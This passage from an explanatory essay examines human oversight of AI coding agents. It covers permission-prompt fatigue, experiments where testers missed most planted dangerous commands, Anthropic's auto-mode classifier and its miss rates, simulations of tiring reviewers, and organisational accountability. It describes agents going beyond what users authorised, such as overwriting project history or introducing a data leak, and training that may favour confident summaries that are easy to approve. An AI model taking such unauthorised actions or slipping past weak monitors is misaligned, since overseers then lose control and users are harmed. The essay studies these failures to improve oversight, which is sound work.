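Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The fall among testers resembles the vigilance decrement, but it accounts for little of the problem. Even if breaks had kept every tester at the early level, they would still have missed about five in six dangerous commands.

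Testers stopped 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. Because the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for testers to catch, adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Sorkin and Woods's model of an alarm and its operator predicts a small gain when two detectors respond to similar evidence.

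The experiment may understate how carefully developers read when their customers' data is at stake, because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Each tester faced one planted command, so the results cover only a first surprise, and people may do better after being surprised once, as the pilots did. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, in which case tiredness explains only part of the later drop.

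Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′) or tell how far a strict threshold for refusing explains their misses. Anthropic also sells the product and published the figures to support a change to it. These limits make 13.6 per cent a poor estimate for careful developers working on their own systems. But the gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be sampling error, and a difference in motivation would have to be very large to close it.

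The article gives a second comparison from real use. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

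The software developer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to approve every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. If 10 of every 1,000 commands were dangerous and 1,000 were run each day, the classifier would let through about one dangerous command a day, while the testers would let through between eight and nine.

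### Single actions or whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This figure shows how rarely a prompt gives them a reason to refuse, which is the condition that produces the prevalence effect. It does not by itself show that users are careless, because if one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 per cent.

According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had already turned prompts off at some time or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off. Experience seems to change how people supervise. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder about an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40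 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have replaced routine approval with watching the agent and stepping in.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, 13 times the rate for prompts to approve single actions. Part of the reason may be that plans are more often unsatisfactory. Users may also reject a plan just to change a detail, and doing so wastes little work. The difference therefore does not prove that people detect danger better in plans. But users can compare a plan's stated purpose with what they wanted, whereas a prompt may show one cryptic command out of context.

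The unit of review also changes the base rate of errors. Suppose the reviewer supervises an agent that takes 1,000 actions in a day, in 50 tasks of 20 actions each, and 10 of the actions are bad. If he judges each action separately, 1 per cent of the actions are bad and he has 29 seconds for each. If he judges whole tasks, and the bad actions fall in 10 different tasks, 20 per cent of the tasks contain an error and he has nearly 10 minutes for each. In the same total time, he can also see how the actions fit together. This would work only for actions that he can undo, because the agent has finished each task by the time he reviews it.

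People seem to want something between approving every step and checking only at the end. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 81 per cent of the 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. This preference does not show that checkpoints caught more errors.

### How developers supervise agents at work

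In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Much of this supervision happened before the agent started work. Developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and drafted plans with it. They also divided large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. One said he had learned "as a hard lesson" not to go completely hands-off.

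Developers rarely watched the agent while it ran. When they intervened, their corrections often failed, and some found it easier to start again with a better instruction. They put most of their effort into reviewing the finished code, which was hard because they had not written it. Each time the agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

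To save time, developers used four shortcuts. The right-hand column applies each to the invoice change.

| Shortcut | How the invoice leak gets through |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The plan says that permissions still apply |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | Every test uses a single customer |
| Skim the changes and the agent's summary | The new lines look competent, and the permission code is in another file |
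| Trust the agent on unfamiliar technology | The reviewer has never worked with a shared cache |

A developer could use all four and still miss the leak, because the same mistaken assumption about the cache could shape the plan, the tests and the summary if one agent produced them all. One developer raised his confidence by giving the same task to two agents and checking whether they agreed, but two agents can also make the same mistake.

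Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company, and most gave agents fairly small tasks. People who supervise agents for hours at a time may have to monitor them more closely.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners in the summer of 2026 and surveyed another 115. Participants' decisions about permission depended on an action's reach and risk, whether it suited the task, and where the agent was running. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access than with destructive actions or access to sensitive data. They also distinguished what they had technically allowed from what they had meant to allow. For example, a user who lets an agent edit a project's files has not necessarily agreed to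 a new way of storing invoices.

The two studies rely largely on what people say they do, so they are good evidence of which shortcuts people take and why, but they cannot show how many faults people miss by taking each one.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If people stop reading after many prompts, sending them more could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this problem. Software gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a person. In Turan's model, the chance that this person correctly stops a dangerous action is

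r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, s is the rate of decline and r_min is the lowest level the reviewer can reach. Turan set s to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions, stops 60 per cent of dangerous ones at the 45th, and from the 65th onwards stops only 20 per cent.

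Turan applied the model to 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult. He had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. When the software escalated everything, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through. At the best setting, it escalated 64 per cent of actions, and 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. The software allowed some dangerous actions at this setting, but the reviewer stopped enough of the others to make up for it. With a perfect reviewer, escalating almost everything would have been best under Turan's assumed costs.

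The same formula gives a similar result for the running example. The table uses the flag from the section on alarms, leaves out the time each check takes, and assumes the bad outputs arrive in random order.

| What the reviewer receives | Outputs sent | Bad outputs among them | Bad outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Flag with a 90% hit rate | 108 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Flag with an 80% hit rate | 50 | 8 | 7.0 |
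| Flag with a 75% hit rate | 37 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Flag with a 50% hit rate | 10 | 5 | 5.0 |

Sending every output to the reviewer works worst because he is already tired when he sees most of the bad ones. With the strictest flag he stays alert, but he never sees half of the bad outputs.

The harm depends on the order of the outputs as well as their number. Suppose the reviewer receives 108 outputs but begins with the 50 most suspicious. He still stops 7.0 bad ones, as before, plus about 0.2 from the other 58, which contain one bad output, so the extra outputs do no harm. A reviewer can sort a queue of finished work this way, but someone answering permission prompts can't, because the agent's commands arrive in the order it needs to run them. The case for limiting escalation is therefore stronger for prompts than for a queue of finished changes.

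Turan assumed the fatigue curve and simulated the reviewer, without measuring any person's performance. The result that more review can be less safe follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The August experiment offers some support for that assumption, because testers' detection fell by about 70 per cent after 50 prompts. But detection began at 17 per cent instead of 100, so a real reviewer may not catch everything even at the start. It is still unknown how many prompts a particular person can handle.

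The simulation also requires a correct label for whether each action is dangerous, and people may disagree about that. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions three times, each time in a different reviewer role. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Agreement among the three was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These reviewers were also simulated, but real colleagues differ in how much risk they accept too.

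### When an agent should ask

Limiting escalation requires deciding which requests are worth a person's attention. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that agents change oversight from issuing commands to allocating attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) show mathematically in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* why, when several agents share one person, it is not enough for each agent to ask whenever it is unsure.

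Suppose the agent writing the invoice change does not know how long the cache may keep an invoice. It can search the company's documents or ask the reviewer. There is a probability p that the documents contain the answer and, if they do, a probability α that each search finds it. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, this chance starts at 30 per cent and falls to 21, 14, 8, 4 and then 2 per cent. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer is not there. If the agent has already asked and has nothing else to do, another search is worthwhile while

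q(k) × (η + w/a) > c,

where η is the cost of the person's answer, w the cost of each period's delay, a the chance that the person is available in a period and c the cost of a search. With η and w at 1, a at 0.5 and c at 0.1, the search has to have at least a 3.3 per cent chance of success. The agent therefore stops after five failures. If it finds the answer earlier, it withdraws its question.

An agent with other work to do can be right to ask a person sooner. It can write the code for displaying invoices while it waits for an answer, whereas searching would delay that work. An agent with nothing else to do may as well search first. In one of the paper's examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent when one unit of other work is added, yet asking is still the better choice. How rarely an agent interrupts people is therefore a poor measure of its performance.

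The best order for answering questions also depends on which other agents are waiting, so a fixed priority score for each task cannot always produce it. Suppose agent A has an urgent task and will probably find its own answer, while agent B has a less urgent task and probably will not. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If agent C is also waiting with a question that only the person can answer, the person should answer B first, because A will probably resolve its own question in the meantime, leaving the person free for C.

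Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three standard rules for asking. Their model assumes that the person always answers correctly and never tires, and that the agent can detect when it lacks information. An agent that wrongly treats permissions as still in force would not ask about the cache.

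*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) examines decisions that an agent made without asking the user. The researchers took real programming sessions in which a user later objected and traced each objection back to the decision that the agent should have left to the user. Other software then has to find that decision without seeing the objection. This method could help identify questions that an agent should have asked, but the examples include only decisions that a user eventually noticed.

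An agent could also learn when to consult its user from the user's past decisions. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 software engineers. Eleven wanted an agent to consult them at key milestones, and 2 wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. The researchers then built Hedwig, an agent that asks less often about the kinds of change its user tends to approve. In a small test with a simulated cautious user, another AI model classified 4 of 11 changes as needing a check. Hedwig asked about all 4 and 2 others, while Claude Code with written instructions asked about 2 of the 4.

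Learning from approvals is risky if people approve without reading. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. An agent that learned from the testers in the August experiment would infer that most of them did not object to dangerous commands. It would be safer to learn mainly from refusals and corrections, which take some thought, or from approvals the person gave after opening the details.

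### Automating routine approval

One response to these problems is to let software handle routine approvals and leave high-stakes decisions to people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering article, explains how the classifier does this. Read-only actions go ahead without a check, as do edits to files inside the project, which people can inspect and reverse later. The remaining actions go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about the actions the filter stopped and releases most of them.

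The company tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real ones in which the agent went further than its user wanted. The error rates would give the following counts for 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous.

| Stage | Dangerous actions blocked (of 10) | Harmless actions blocked (of 990) | Share of blocked actions that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 9.3 | 84 | 10% |
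| Both stages | 8.3 | 4 | 68% |

A company could instead send everything the fast filter stops to a person, who would receive about 93 prompts. To do better than the slower stage, that person would have to stop more than 89 per cent of the dangerous actions among them. The testers, who had no warning that a command was suspicious, stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands.

The 17 per cent miss rate for both stages is higher than the 11 per cent in the August experiment, probably in part because the commands planted in that experiment were obviously dangerous. The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The test also included only actions that somebody had refused or a later check had flagged, so it left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

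In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up" a proposed change has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Users know best what they meant. This suggests reserving prompts for actions that are both harmful and ambiguous, and asking about the ambiguity ("Do you also want to overwrite the history?") instead of showing a command to approve.

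Having users write the rules is less promising. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Salerno and colleagues report that rules people wrote in advance blocked fewer unauthorised actions than either approving each action or automated review. People had explicitly approved most of the unauthorised actions that occurred.

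On this evidence, automating routine approval is better than having people click through prompts. It does not help with the invoice leak, because the faulty lines are edits inside the project, which the classifier allows without a check. Somebody still has to review the code, but automation could free time for that review. If a developer spends five seconds on each of 200 prompts a day, removing them saves about 17 minutes, enough for three more five-minute checks.

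Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Someone has to define "high-stakes" before the agent starts, and the reviewer may then have to judge a change without having followed the work, after the agent has run for hours without needing help. In October 2026 the company said it would extend the automated check to most of its Claude apps, which will put many more people in this position.

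### Designing agents around the overseer's awareness

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents need a different design because "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's ironies to AI agents, contending that people who let agents do the work lose the skill, attention and situation awareness they need to supervise it. They want developers to treat these human needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

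They propose several measures that software developers could build in. Reviewers might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at a high-stakes moment. The agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review. Automated checks could handle anything that needs no judgement. The organisation using the agent would add breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. It would also plant known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them.

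One such measure is the box on the reviewer's opening screen where he writes who will be able to open an invoice. It addresses the actual fault better than a permission prompt would, because he has to follow a request through the cache to fill it in correctly. But if it appeared on all 1,000 outputs, he would soon fill it in by habit.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. Companies may train agents partly on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. The researchers suggest checking approvals against independent measures of review quality before using them for training. The loop is plausible, but they do not show that it has occurred.

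Their paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. The paper replies that tired people do not read explanations closely, and that no display can fix a workload that is too large. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has yet shown AI to be that reliable, and that laws require oversight now.

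The reply about adaptation has the weakest support. People may develop better habits as they use agents, and the experienced users who interrupted more often may already have done so. Much of the evidence that supervising agents erodes skill comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results. But the case for redesign does not depend on long-term decline, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands within a single session and developers struggled to follow code they had not written.

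Earlier experiments support several of the measures, such as answering before seeing the AI's advice and practising with an aid's mistakes, but nobody has tested the whole set on people supervising agents. Some measures also conflict with what users want or could do harm. People tend to dislike procedures that make them think first, and software that records how long each reviewer spends on a case is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers reward slow reviews, reviewers may leave cases open for longer without checking them more carefully.

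### Spreading oversight across organisations

Even with a well-designed screen, one person is still responsible for a system that other people built, bought and configured. Passi and Singh argue that this person needs to know the agent's limits, have a usable view of its actions, control what it can do and have a chance to intervene in time. A pause button provides only the last of these. They warn that without the other three, the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

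They divide the remedies between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Builders should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and show the few cues that matter for a task instead of everything the agent did. Organisations should decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or demand that it repeat the work, and give those people the time and training to do so. Organisations should also make access to the agent's records a condition of buying it.

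The public record suggests that builders have concentrated on recording what agents do, which is easier than providing checks and ways to recover from mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 publicly available items about agent systems and found records of actions much easier to inspect than where an agent stops for a check, whether the checker is independent or how a user can recover from a mistake. Companies may have such controls without publishing them. A user who has only a record must discover and prove an error after it is too late to prevent it.

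At the invoice company, the billing team could be responsible for the two-customer test. A security specialist could decide which files an agent may change without a second reviewer, and the reviewer could be allowed to delay a release. None of these people would have to read 1,000 outputs a day. They would need expertise, though. In the fly experiment, only someone who knew how the laboratory calculates averages could see that a correct number came from an unacceptable method.

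Passi and Singh base their argument partly on fieldwork in a laboratory where scientists were testing agents and had time to examine the agents' steps. A business that uses agents to save labour may not give its staff that time. Sharing responsibility can also lead each person to assume that somebody else has checked, as the second student in Skitka's pairs may have done. The billing team's test therefore needs a named owner who updates it when the invoice page changes.
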